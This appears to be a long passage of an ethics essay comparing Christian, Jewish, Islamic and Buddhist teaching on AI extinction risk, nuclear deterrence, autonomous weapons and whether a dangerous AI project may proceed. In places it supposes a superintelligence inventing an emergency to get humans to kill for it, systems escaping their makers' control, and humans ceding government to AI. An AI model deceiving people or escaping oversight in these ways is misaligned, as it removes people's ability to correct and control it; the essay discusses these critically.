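Christians disagree about whether some acts are always wrong. Protestant writers once accused the Jesuits of teaching that the end justifies the means. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books observed that by the 1980s Catholics were among the few groups still insisting that it does not, while some Protestants thought love could justify almost anything. The reviewer noted exceptions on both sides and recalled that Luther had allowed bigamy for reasons of state.

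### C. S. Lewis on survival at all costs

Three years after Hiroshima, the literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis (1948), in *On Living in an Atomic Age*, applied the same principle to the whole species. He reminded readers frightened of the bomb that they would all die someday even without it. He hoped that if it came, they would be praying, teaching, bathing the children or playing darts. Some replied that they feared more for civilisation than for themselves. He answered that civilisation would end anyway because, according to physics, the universe will eventually be unable to support life.

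Lewis's essay gives good advice against panic but is a poor guide to policy. When an online forum reposted it for people worried about AI, one reader objected that it matters a great deal if humanity ends thousands or millions of times sooner than it has to. Lewis had already partly conceded the point. He wrote that passengers on a ship that will sink sooner or later would still take an interest in the news that the boiler might blow up now.

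Lewis's moral conclusion does not depend on these consolations. He held that people should follow the law of love and temperance even when it seems suicidal, and should never put survival first, including the survival of the species. Human survival, he wrote, is "not worth having unless it can be had by honourable and merciful means". He also predicted that nothing is more likely to destroy a species than a determination to survive by any means. The AI race gives this some support, since each company that builds out of fear of its rivals gives them a reason to build faster. But the prediction might be false in a particular case, and Lewis plainly meant his rule to hold even then.

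### The argument over nuclear deterrence

Lewis did not explain what a government should do when an enemy has atomic bombs. Catholics argued about this for the next four decades. Their debate is the closest precedent for AI because it also involved a conflict between an absolute moral rule and the need to avert a danger to everyone. In *Gaudium et Spes* (1965), paragraph 80, the Second Vatican Council condemned any act of war aimed indiscriminately at destroying whole cities as a crime against God and humanity. The council did not judge deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unbearable retaliation. In 1982 John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence could still be "morally acceptable" as a step towards disarmament.

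The following year the American bishops tried to apply this to their own country's weapons. In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the National Conference of Catholic Bishops ruled out any attack on cities, even in retaliation for one, and could see no situation that would justify starting a nuclear war. Officials assured them that the United States did not target Soviet civilians "as such". But the bishops also learned that military planners had identified 60 military targets within Moscow alone. The officials agreed that a large exchange of missiles would kill almost as many civilians as a deliberate attack on cities. The bishops concluded that they could accept deterrence only under strict conditions:

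- The weapons could serve only to prevent others from using theirs, which excluded plans to fight and win a nuclear war.
- The country could keep enough weapons to deter an attack but could not seek superiority.
- Deterrence had to be a step towards disarmament, and every new weapon had to pass that test.

They told Catholics that these were practical judgments on which people of good will might differ, but that the immunity of civilians was a binding principle. Yet they taught that nobody may intend evil, even to save their own life or the lives of those they love. If the nuclear threat included an intention to kill civilians, no conditions could make it acceptable.

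The Catholic theologian Germain Grisez had already pressed this point. Grisez (1982), in *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent*, argued that the American deterrent depended on murderous intent. He developed the case with the lawyer John Finnis and the philosopher Joseph Boyle in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). In a sympathetic review, *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To*, the philosopher James Hanink sets out their argument, which has five steps:

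1. Nobody may intentionally kill innocent people.
2. Nobody may intend what they may not do, because an intention already shapes the character of the person who forms it.
3. An intention with a condition attached is still an intention. A bank robber who will shoot his hostage only if the guards attack has resolved to kill, even if he hopes and expects that they won't.
4. The deterrent requires such an intention, because each side threatens to destroy the other's cities if it loses its own, and to destroy the other's whole society if the attack is unlimited.
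5. The West must therefore give up the deterrent at once.

Grisez argued that the civilian deaths are part of the plan, because the fear of them is supposed to deter the enemy. In his view, they are therefore not just a side effect, which the doctrine of double effect can sometimes excuse.

The three authors had no sympathy for the Soviet Union. They expected disarmament to lead to Soviet domination and believed the West had a serious duty to defend itself. But a duty does not permit every means of fulfilling it. Doctors have a duty to treat patients with kidney failure, but they may not take kidneys from healthy people by force. Grisez refused to say "better red than dead" because he knew of no scale on which to weigh one against the other, and his own version was "Better anything than mortal sin".

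Critics suggested that the threat might be a bluff, since a president could secretly resolve never to fire and the enemy would still be afraid. Finnis and colleagues replied that no president can bluff alone, because submarine crews have to be ready to obey and many citizens have to support the policy. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books accepted this but raised another possibility, that the weapons deter simply because they exist and nobody can be sure what their owners would do. Grisez had conceded that a country might conceivably have a deterrent like that, but he said the United States had publicly committed itself to one that depends on the threat to fire.

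*Just Say No*, a Catholic reviewer's article in Crisis Magazine, was more hostile. It argued that American disarmament would remove an important check on a Soviet attack against China and encourage other countries to build bombs. It also argued that natural law reasoning has always paid attention to history and consequences, so we should suspect any reasoning that leads us to accept disaster. The reviewer was probably right that the authors had underestimated the dangers of disarmament. But those dangers do not show which of the five steps is false. To escape the conclusion, one has to deny either that the deterrent involves an intention to kill innocent people or that such an intention is always wrong.

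Weighing the consequences doesn't clearly favour the threat either. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) argued for American nuclear disarmament because he thought it would make the worst outcome less likely, even if it made a much less terrible outcome somewhat more likely. Few people on either side expected the Soviet Union to dissolve, as it did four years after Finnis and his colleagues published their book. Nobody can know what would have happened without the deterrent, but the forecasts people used to justify threatening millions of civilians had mostly left out the Soviet collapse, which was the most important event.

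Catholic teaching has since moved closer to the three authors' view. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, which John Paul II approved in 1992, says that deterrence gives rise to "strong moral reservations". In 2014 Vatican diplomats told a conference in Vienna that possessing nuclear weapons is itself immoral. Gregory Reichberg explains in *Nuclear Deterrence* (Nebel and Reichberg, 2015) that the diplomats saw this as the same principle applied to new facts. The church had accepted deterrence on condition that it led to disarmament, and after several decades the nuclear powers had made little progress. Pope Francis repeated the condemnation of possession at Hiroshima in 2019. Leo XIV returns to the subject in paragraph 194 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, shortly before his rules on AI weapons.

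If the argument about conditional intentions is sound, the government in the opening example may not even threaten to destroy the city, however useful the threat might be. Attacking an empty data centre would be different, because it need not involve any intention to kill. The history shows how easily a temporary permission becomes permanent, so Christians who tolerate a dangerous AI race until governments agree on a treaty should decide in advance how little progress would make them withdraw their support.

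### Lethal decisions and "necessary sacrifices"

In *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI*, the US bishops define lethal autonomous weapons as systems that use AI to find and kill people or destroy infrastructure without a human operator intervening. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense, because a person controls it.

In paragraphs 197 to 200 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo argues that moral judgment is more than calculation because it requires conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person. He therefore says that people may not entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes him as also requiring that lethal force stay out of "opaque or automated processes" and under "effective, self-aware and responsible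 human control".

Effective, self-aware and responsible control are three separate requirements. Control is hardly effective if the officer cannot stop the attack in time. An officer who approves 300 targets an hour has 12 seconds for each, which is too little time to judge whether a building is a school. Self-aware control presumably means that the officer knows he is deciding to kill someone and understands why the system chose that person. For control to be responsible, someone must be answerable afterwards, so a commander must not be able to blame every mistake on the software.

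A utilitarian would ask whether the weapon kills fewer civilians than human soldiers would. If it does, insisting on human control leads to more civilian deaths, which is a serious objection. Armies can get much of the benefit, though, by using AI to warn an officer that a target looks civilian, or to block a strike until someone has checked. Leo's limits allow this because a person still decides whether to kill. But they would rule out a fully autonomous weapon even if it were more accurate than any human, and Christians who defend the limits have to accept the civilian deaths that such a weapon would have prevented.

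His rule also differs from the norm against killing the innocent, because an autonomous weapon that killed only enemy soldiers in a just war would not violate that norm. The rule depends on the claim that a machine has no conscience and cannot take responsibility, and it is as firm as that claim. Most Christians accept the claim, but some theologians think it could one day stop being true.

Paragraph 117 warns more broadly about "necessary sacrifices". People could easily come to justify such sacrifices with longtermist arithmetic, which can value a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction at a billion lives. A planner who accepted that figure could kill a million people to achieve the reduction and conclude that the benefit was a thousand times the loss. Most utilitarians would object that such plans rarely work and that people who make them destroy the trust on which safety depends. These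 are good objections, but whether they hold depends on the facts of each case.

Christians admire sacrifice when people make it themselves. A firefighter may risk his life for strangers, and a company may give up its profits to avoid endangering the public. But the claim that a sacrifice is necessary is suspect when it comes from people who will not make the sacrifice.

### Handing government to an AI

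On 25 November 2026 Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both said humans should stay in charge. Anthropic replied that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

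Whatever the employees meant, the idea deserves a serious answer, because an AI government might be safer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the risk of human extinction this century is 10 percent if humans keep governing themselves and 1 percent if a superintelligence governs them. Reducing the risk by nine percentage points would prevent 720 million expected deaths among people now alive. A utilitarian who believed these figures would have a strong reason to hand over power, and would mainly want to know whether the system was aligned and whether the estimate was reliable.

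Self-government is an important good, but the nuclear debate suggests that no absolute norm requires people to keep it whatever happens. Finnis and his colleagues were prepared to live under Soviet rule rather than commit murder. Christians have lived under emperors, dictators and foreign occupiers without sinning merely by being ruled.

The better objections concern authority and permanence. Governments decide on wars, policing and imprisonment, so a superintelligence with full power would constantly make the lethal and irreversible decisions that Leo says people may not entrust to it. Officials also hold their power on behalf of others, including people not yet born, and it is hard to see how they could have the right to give it away forever. A transfer that humans could never reverse might itself count as an existential catastrophe, because even if the AI saved people's lives, they would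 have lost something else that efforts to avoid existential risk are meant to protect.

The Bible contains a similar bargain. In 1 Samuel 8 the Israelites ask for a king to lead them and fight their battles. The prophet Samuel warns that a king will take their sons for his army and the best of their fields, and that they will one day cry out for relief. They insist, and God lets them have one. The story suggests that trading freedom for safety is more often foolish than absolutely wrong. But Israel's kings died, prophets rebuked them, and subjects sometimes rebelled successfully. Soviet rule was less terrible than nuclear war partly because it could end, as it did when Poland recovered its independence in 1989. People may have no comparable hope under an AI ruler that does not age and outthinks all of them.

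Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is therefore useful, as long as people can take the task back. A city might let an AI run its traffic lights or draft its budget if elected officials can overrule it. But officials could stop overruling it without deciding to. If a minister has followed the system's advice every time for five years and no longer has staff who could work out an alternative, the system governs that ministry, even if the minister keeps the legal authority. Christians could accept a good deal of help from AI that people can still overrule in practice. If the only alternative were extinction, they might even accept a temporary AI administration, though not one with the authority to kill.

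### Letting everyone die to keep one rule

Utilitarians have a simpler and harsher objection to absolute norms. Suppose killing one innocent child is the only way to stop a machine that will otherwise kill everyone, including the child. A Christian who refuses saves nobody, and seems to care more about avoiding guilt than about eight billion lives. Christians have answered in roughly three ways.

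Some hold to the rule even here. Finnis and his colleagues would say that someone who refuses to kill the child does not murder those who then die, and that killing the child cannot become right because others plan something worse. The Gospel of John gives this answer some force, because in it the high priest Caiaphas argues for Jesus's death by saying that it is better for one man to die than for the whole nation to perish (11:50). Christians who take this view must be willing to say that everyone should die rather than one person commit murder, and to say it on behalf of billions who may disagree. Belief in providence and eternal life makes this easier to accept, but only for those who share the faith.

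Others allow a threshold of danger above which the norm gives way. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer, who is not a Christian, defended this position in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that the Nazi threat to destroy Britain met the threshold and could justify bombing German cities, though the bomber crews still bore guilt for killing unjustly. Human extinction meets the threshold if any danger does. But a Christian who accepts such a threshold has to give up the plain meaning of Romans 3:8. The book's reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* thought it intellectual suicide to call an act wrong and also say that one has to do it.

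A threshold is also dangerous in practice, because somebody has to decide when the risk has reached it. If a 10 percent chance of extinction is enough, anyone who believes Hubinger's estimate could claim permission to murder AI researchers, and the rule would fail when fear made people most want to break it.

Another answer is that the case is unrealistic. Real people never know that one killing will save humanity and that nothing else will. They act under deadlines, on rumours and incomplete intelligence, and the researchers they kill might have been about to fix the problem. John Paul II's doubts about calculating consequences are strongest here. This answer also appeals to many utilitarians, who have good reasons to want a firm rule against murder. However, it leaves open whether the killing would be wrong in principle, and better forecasting would weaken it. A superintelligence might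 predict the results of a killing more reliably than any general could. It might also invent an emergency to get humans to kill for it, so if it advised murder, that would be a strong reason to switch it off.

The first answer is the most faithful to the tradition. The third is the most useful in public policy, because people who disagree about the imaginary child can still agree that an AI safety plan should never make an exception to allow murder.

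### Making survival an idol and hiding behind norms

An idol is a created thing that people put in God's place. Survival has become an idol when people can name nothing they would refuse to do for it. A government that promises to do "whatever it takes" to win the AI race should be able to say what it would not do, and its citizens have reason to worry if it cannot. Companies and nations can also make idols of their own survival. They easily come to believe that the world's survival depends on theirs, and they then use that belief to excuse whatever keeps them ahead.

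Other people use absolute norms to avoid hard choices. A prohibition rules out one course of action, but people must still choose among the rest. When the American bishops opposed using nuclear weapons first, they recognised that this created an obligation to develop other means of defence. A Christian who refuses to bomb the engineers' city still has to consider inspections, sanctions, sabotage of equipment and negotiation, all of which have drawbacks and may fail.

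People also avoid hard choices by stretching a norm to cover cases it does not fit. Someone who calls every risky AI project murder, for example, can avoid examining how large the risk is or what the builders have done about it. The norm against intentional killing does not settle whether Anthropic's engineers may continue, because they do not intend to kill anyone. The answer depends on how much danger they may impose on others, for what reason and with what precautions.

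## Comparing how Judaism, Islam and Buddhism rank the saving of life

Jewish and Muslim jurists worked out detailed rules about how much people may do to stay alive, while Buddhists approach the question by starting from the suffering of every being that can feel. Some rules that look distinctively Christian have close parallels in other religions.

### The Jewish duty to save life

In Leviticus 18:5, God gives the Israelites laws by which a person shall live. The rabbis added "and not die by them", and inferred that a danger to life suspends nearly every commandment. Jews call this duty *pikuach nefesh*, the saving of a life. An observant Jew who would not normally drive on the Sabbath must do so to take a neighbour with chest pains to hospital. An early rabbinic passage in the online library Sefaria extends the duty to doubtful cases, so the driver need not be sure that the neighbour is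 having a heart attack.

The exceptions appear in the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate. My Jewish Learning's *Sanhedrin 74* quotes the ruling that a person under threat of death may break any prohibition except those on idolatry, forbidden sexual relations and murder. Hadran's *Sanhedrin 74* adds that in public, or during religious persecution, Jews may have to die rather than break any commandment.

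The Talmud explains the exception for murder with a story. A man came to a sage because the governor of his town had ordered him to kill someone or die himself. The sage told him to accept death, and asked who could say that his blood was redder than the other man's. The Jerusalem Talmud applies the rule even when one death would save many people, where that reason seems to fail. If attackers tell a group of travellers to hand over one of them or all die, the travellers must all die rather than choose a victim. They may hand over a man whom the attackers have named, though the rabbis disagreed about whether he must also deserve death. Jewish law therefore also forbids murdering one person to save many, a prohibition that Christians base on Romans 3:8.

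Jewish law and strict Christian teaching differ more over lesser wrongs. Augustine taught that nobody may lie, even to save a life, and many Catholic moralists have followed him. In Jewish law, saving a life overrides all but three prohibitions, and lying is not one of the three. An engineer who could stop the release of a deadly AI system only by lying to her manager could therefore do so under Jewish law, but not under Augustine's teaching.

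### A statistical risk to everyone

In Jewish law, the duty to save life is clearest when a particular person is in danger now. Ezekiel Landau, an eighteenth-century rabbi in Prague, forbade autopsies that would merely advance medical knowledge. Grossman (2024), a rabbinical judge, traces the requirement for a patient "before us" to this ruling.

Two leading rabbis of twentieth-century Jerusalem disagreed about when a future danger justifies breaking the Sabbath. As Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Conduct on Weekdays as a Standard for Pikuach Nefesh* explains, Eliezer Waldenberg held that even a remote chance of death is enough if the danger is present, but that a future danger has to be likely. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach counted as a danger whatever most people would run from on an ordinary weekday. He would let first-aid stations and police patrols in a large city work on the Sabbath, because experience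 shows that emergencies happen there every day. He would keep medical schools closed, because their students take days off anyway.

Waldenberg objected that people's fears vary too much, citing a famous authority who summoned a professor over every small worry. He also asked what would follow if some people foolishly saw no need to hurry to someone in danger. Yitzchak Koffman, who wrote a book on Jewish law in the army, partly answers this by relying on experts. Wild animals cause nearly all alarms on an electronic border fence, but soldiers may still investigate an alarm on the Sabbath if their commander would send them at once on a weekday, even if the soldiers themselves would dawdle.

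Under Waldenberg's rule, Hubinger's 10 percent might be too low to count, because the danger is in the future and has a less than even chance of occurring. Auerbach's rule depends on how people behave, and most people do not run from AI. Koffman would look to the experts, but many of those who most fear AI systems still work on them. If they do so because of commercial pressure, their conduct is poor evidence that the danger is small, much like the conduct of lazy soldiers.

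Auerbach's city also differs from AI because its residents face separate risks rather than a shared one. If each of a million residents has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an emergency on a given day, the city will have about 10 emergencies that day, and a day with none will come about once in 22,000 days. If eight billion people each face a separate 10 percent chance of death, about 800 million of them will almost certainly die. If they instead share a single 10 percent risk, there is a 90 percent chance that nobody dies and a 10 percent chance that everyone does. The expected number of deaths is the same, so a utilitarian who counted only people now alive would treat the two risks as equal. A jurist who relies on experience would recognise only the separate risks, because no one has experienced the shared one. The border fence is a better model for AI, because soldiers check every alarm in case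 it is the rare one that matters.

These rulings cover when people may break a commandment to avert a danger, and do not permit anyone to create a danger. An AI company's position is closer to that of the householder in Deuteronomy 22:8, who must build a parapet around a flat roof even though most guests would never fall off it. The hope of a future cure also does not automatically count as an emergency. Grossman reports that a researcher believed his unit was close to a COVID-19 vaccine that could save thousands of lives. Rabbi Asher Weiss ruled that the researcher could not work on it on the Sabbath. A student of Auerbach's was more lenient, and would let a laboratory run on the Sabbath if it already ran continuously in shifts.

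### Jewish writing on AI

At a meeting with representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI in April 2026, Rabbi Joseph Potasnik quoted the command in Deuteronomy to "choose life". Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026) reports that he compared AI to the tree of knowledge in Eden, because knowledge without guardrails can be dangerous. The other Jewish leaders in the article worry about lost jobs, the power of a few companies, and people who treat AI as an idol, but none of them argues about extinction.

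Kalman (2024), in *On AI, Jewish Thought Has Something Distinct to Say*, doesn't either, but he departs from the usual Christian view of machines. He thinks Jews should consider giving some level of personhood to AI systems that present themselves as people, because Jewish law already recognises degrees of personhood in borderline cases. He admits that tying worth to behaviour could harm people with disabilities, so he wants biological humanity to count as well. He also compares alignment with God's long effort to get humans to follow his laws.

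Grossman (2024), in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, discusses an older source on made beings, a Talmudic story in which the sage Rava creates a man. When the creature cannot answer a question, another sage tells it to return to its dust. Gershon Leiner, a Hasidic rabbi, concluded that the creature was a beast in human form, which people may kill, but thought that a perfectly righteous person could have made a genuine human. Most Christians would reject that possibility.

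Some Jewish writers mention the end of humanity. Dunner, in *Wrestling with the Future*, discusses Yudkowsky's warnings and the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that AI will make humans obsolete. In Mosaic's *What Artificial Intelligence Has in Store for Judaism* (2024), the computer scientist Moshe Koppel acknowledges threats to human safety but writes mostly about the future of traditional Judaism. Jewish writers have given the end of humanity much less attention than sermons written by chatbots, although the duty to save life would seem the obvious starting point for discussing AI.

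### Hans Jonas and the duty to continue

Hans Jonas, a German Jewish philosopher who left Germany after Hitler took power, addressed humanity's survival in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). TheCollector quotes his rule that the effects of what we do must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". People kept alive as pets by a machine would hardly be living a "genuine human life". According to *Hans Jonas and Responsibility* (2026), he regarded each generation as a trustee of the human future, with no right to gamble that future for its own benefit.

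Jonas argues for this on philosophical grounds, without relying on the Torah, and *The Unspeakable and Beyond* sets out his reasoning. Living things keep themselves alive through metabolism, and Jonas sees this as a purpose of the organism's own. Because a purpose can succeed or fail, he concludes that good and bad already exist in nature, and that anyone able to recognise the good is obliged to respond to it. As far as we know, only humans can recognise it, so Jonas thinks they must make sure that responsible beings continue to exist.

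The weak step in Jonas's argument is from the organism's good to our duty. Plague bacteria also maintain themselves, but we have no duty to keep them alive. *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a dissertation on Jonas, argues that his argument is untenable as it stands but that some of its problems can be overcome. This step is easier to justify in Aquinas's natural law because he believed that God gave creatures their purposes, but that also makes his view harder to accept for people who do not believe in God.

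### The aims of Islamic law

Muslim jurists often reason from the purposes of the law as a whole. Al-Ghazali, a Persian scholar who died in 1111, gave the classic list of five things the law protects: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Al-Shatibi, who died in 1388, developed the theory further. In *Maqasid al-Shariah*, Hashem credits him with the most authoritative version, in which each aim can have one of three levels of priority, which jurists call necessities, needs and improvements. For example, food for a starving family is a necessity, while a better recipe is an improvement.

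Muslim jurists usually rank religion first among the things Islamic law protects, yet Islam makes large allowances for survival. The Qur'an lets a starving person eat forbidden food (2:173) and excuses believers who deny their faith under compulsion while their hearts remain firm (16:106). Christianity and Judaism are more demanding about denying the faith. Christians honoured martyrs who refused even to pretend, and Jewish law is strict about idolatry.

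Al-Ghazali also considered whether people may kill the innocent to save others. He ruled that passengers on a sinking boat may not throw a fellow passenger overboard to save the rest. But if an enemy advances behind Muslim captives and will otherwise kill the whole Muslim community, including the captives, the defenders may attack even though the captives will die. He required that the danger threaten the whole community, that it be certain, and that there be no other way to avert it. Some Christians could also permit the attack by double effect, since the defenders aim at the enemy and not at the captives. A 10 percent forecast does not meet al-Ghazali's requirement of certainty, so nobody could use his ruling to justify killing AI researchers.

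A saying of Muhammad forbids causing harm or returning it, and jurists add the maxim that preventing harm comes before securing benefits. *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026) applies both principles to AI. Scholars must exclude whatever is clearly forbidden before they weigh benefits against harms. If an AI tutor would improve children's results but might expose them to harmful material, preventing the exposure takes priority. Responsibility stays with people because AI is a tool. The paper cites Muhammad's ruling that someone who practises medicine without being known as a physician is liable for the harm he causes, and it condemns developers who knowingly expose people to foreseeable harm.

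In their longest example, they would let AI look up religious rulings but not issue them. They do not discuss human extinction, though their method could cover it. They accept the principle of blocking the means to harm, which lets scholars restrict something before the harm is certain. A company's promised benefits would therefore count for less than they do in the utilitarian formula. A race is a harder case because holding back might be dangerous too. The jurists' rule is then to choose the lesser harm, which would require the same doubtful forecasts the utilitarians need.

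### Buddhist concern for all sentient beings

Buddhists do not believe that a creator made humans in his image, and Buddhism does not give the human species the kind of special rank that Genesis does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics in Indian Buddhism* describes a cycle of rebirth through the realms of gods, titans, humans, animals, hungry ghosts and hells. In this view, a woman alive today may once have been a deer. The first Buddhist precept forbids killing deer as well as people.

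Buddhists consider human life precious because they regard it as the best state in which to reach enlightenment. An early text compares the chance of being born human to the chance that a blind turtle, surfacing once a century, will put its head through a yoke drifting on the ocean. Human extinction would end this opportunity without ending suffering, since on this view the dead would be reborn elsewhere. A Buddhist who believes in rebirth therefore has no reason to welcome a painless extinction, though a utilitarian who thought that life contains more misery than happiness might.

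Buddhists are close to Singer on machine minds. An article in the magazine Tricycle bases moral standing on the capacity to suffer and argues that AI systems, like lawnmowers, cannot suffer. According to Buddhistdoor Global, the sociologist James Hughes thinks a truly sentient AI would need craving and the illusion of a self. If such an AI could never reach enlightenment, its designers would have condemned it to inescapable suffering. A utilitarian might still approve of making it if its life were pleasant enough, so the two views are not identical.

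Buddhists also give intention more weight than utilitarians do, and they disagree among themselves about killing to save others. In a Mahayana scripture, a ship's captain learns that a passenger plans to murder 500 merchants. He kills the man out of compassion, partly to spare him the consequences of the crime, and is ready to suffer in hell for it. Theravada Buddhists generally hold that no deliberate killing is free of ill will.

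Recent Buddhist writing on AI mentions extinction only in passing. Future of Life Institute's *A Buddhist Perspective on AI* argues that the danger lies in systems that capture people's attention and so weaken their ability to form intentions freely. Another Tricycle article mentions fears of a race to extinction and attributes the race to develop AI largely to the desire for money and power. This explanation is plausible, but it offers little help in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

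### What is peculiar to Christians

| Question | Christians | Jews | Muslims | Buddhists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May someone deny the faith to stay alive? | No | Not by worshipping an idol | Yes, outwardly | Not a central question |
| May someone lie to save a life? | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| May someone kill an innocent person to save many? | No, for those who accept absolute norms | No | No, with al-Ghazali's narrow exception | Disputed |
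| Who has the highest worth? | Humans | Humans | Humans | No species as such |

Christians and Jews both believe that humans are made in the image of God, and both forbid murder even for a good cause. This helps to explain how they could make a joint statement on AI in 2025. Christians differ mostly in their reasons, especially their beliefs about Christ and grace. The strictest Christians also forbid more acts, even to save a life.

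### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The best-known agreement on AI between religions, the Rome Call, began as a Catholic project. Rome Call's *The Call* lists the Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and Italy's Ministry of Innovation as its first signatories, on 28 February 2020. Jewish and Muslim representatives joined on 10 January 2023, in what FAO's *AI Ethics* calls an Abrahamic commitment. Pope Francis (2023) greeted Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah in his address to participants in the "Rome Call" meeting. In July 2024 the organisers took the agreement to Hiroshima, where Rome Call counted eleven world religions and sixteen new signatories.

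The Call has six principles: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. They suit uses such as a bank's AI-based loan decisions. They do not mention extinction, loss of control or war, and they set no limit on how powerful a system may become. Only a generous reading of "reliability" might cover a system that escapes its makers. Accountability requires that someone always take responsibility for what a machine does, but that would be of little use if no one survived to hold that person to account.

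The Rome Call's conditions require endorsers to make concrete commitments, promote the principles and report on their work, but they set no point at which a company must stop. People who cite the Call as proof that the world's religions have dealt with AI risk are relying more on the number of signatures than on its text. It would be better to ask which project a signatory would have to abandon. The six principles give no clear answer for a laboratory building superintelligence.

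## Judging whether a dangerous AI project may go ahead

The engineers who build superintelligence do not mean to kill anyone, so the norm against intentional killing does not stop them. Christian ethics has other rules for people who pursue something good and endanger others by doing so. Catholic moralists developed them for cases such as self-defence, surgery and bombing in war. A Christian can apply them to an AI project in six steps:

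1. Describe the act, including the danger it creates.
2. Check what the builders are choosing to do and what they want to achieve by it.
3. Apply the four conditions of double effect, the doctrine on when people may do something with a good aim although they foresee that it will also cause harm.
4. Ask whether there is a safer way to achieve the same good.
5. Check whether the builders have taken due care.
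6. Judge what each helper contributes to any wrong.

### Describing the act

People who run a project tend to describe it by its purpose, such as curing cancer. A full description also includes how they pursue that purpose. In a dangerous AI project, they train and run a system that may become more capable than they are, without knowing how to control it.

Philosophers disagree about how to determine what someone is doing. Sophie Grace Chappell argues in *What have I done?* that our shared understanding settles it, so people cannot change what they are doing by thinking about it differently. If most informed people would call a project "gambling with our lives", as Coxon did, that may be what the company is doing. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues more narrowly that a person intends only a goal and the means they think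 necessary for it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his comrades intends to absorb the blast, and his death is a side effect even though it is almost certain. By this standard extinction would also be a side effect, but the company would still have to answer for it at the later steps.

Some projects fail at the second step. A company that wants AI to replace humanity has a wrong aim, and a group that builds a system to design plagues chooses a wrong act. Nobody needs an estimate of the risk to reject these projects. But most AI companies want to cure diseases and make money, and writing software is not wrong in itself.

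### The four conditions of double effect

The doctrine goes back to Aquinas's discussion of self-defence in *Homicide*, question 64 in the second half of the second part of his *Summa Theologiae*. He argues that a single act can have two effects, only one of which the person intends. Someone who fights off an attacker can intend only to save his own life, even if the attacker dies. But he must not use more force than he needs.

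Later theologians turned this into a general test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949, with four conditions:

- The act itself is good or at least morally neutral.
- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

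A pilot who bombs an arms factory, knowing that some civilians nearby will die, may meet all four conditions. A pilot who bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale fails the second and third, because their deaths are his means. A doctor who treats kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine fails only the fourth. The doctor wants to relieve the pain, but kidney stones are not a grave enough reason to risk the patient's life.

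Most AI companies meet the first three conditions, since a cure for cancer would not come from anyone's death. A laboratory that released a dangerous model to frighten governments into regulating AI would not meet all three, because it would be using the harm to get the good result.

The dispute is therefore mostly about proportion. The encyclopedia cites Peter Cataldo, who says that Catholic moralists consider how bad the effect is, how much it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strong the duty is to prevent it. Human extinction is as bad as an earthly effect can be, but it is far from certain. Cataldo's list gives a company factors to consider but no method for combining them.

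Moschella thinks that goods such as life, knowledge and friendship cannot be added up because they have no common unit. In her view, a reason for accepting a side effect is proportionate if accepting it breaks no other moral norm, and the most relevant norm is usually the Golden Rule. She suggests that a pilot ask whether he would still bomb the target if a camp holding prisoners from his own army stood next to it. An American AI company could ask whether it would accept the same risk from a Chinese laboratory that promised the same cures. The companies' fear of less responsible rivals suggests that they would not accept it.

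This test has a limit, because a woman dying of cancer might gladly accept a 5 percent risk of death for a cure. But she can accept that risk only for herself, and the project would impose it on everyone.

### A safer way and due care

Aquinas's limit on force has become a general duty to look for less harmful alternatives. According to the encyclopedia, Michael Walzer argued that people who foresee harming others must be willing to take extra risks themselves, or give up part of the benefit, to reduce that harm. For an AI company, this could mean giving up profit or its lead over rivals.

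In the article after the one on self-defence, Aquinas asks whether someone who kills by accident is guilty of homicide. He answers that an accident is not a sin, because nobody willed it. But if people ought to remove a danger and do not, the death that follows is in some sense voluntary. This can happen when they are doing something wrong, or something permissible without enough care. His example is Lamech, a figure in Genesis said to have killed a man he mistook for an animal. Aquinas thinks Lamech was guilty because he had not taken enough care to check that he wasn't aiming at a person.

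This article suits AI better than the one on self-defence. Riedener notes that Aquinas seems to use "foreseen" for effects that a person knows for certain will follow, and no company knows for certain that its AI will kill everyone. The rule on due care, however, covers unintended deaths that someone might have prevented.

The standard of due care depends on the danger. Before anyone runs a system that could escape control, they should at least know how to correct it and shut it down. According to Nolan, Marks said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". An architect who doesn't know how to make a tower stand may keep working on the drawings, but may not let people move in. A company might likewise take due care with its present models, whose risk Hubinger considers low, and still have no right to build superintelligence.

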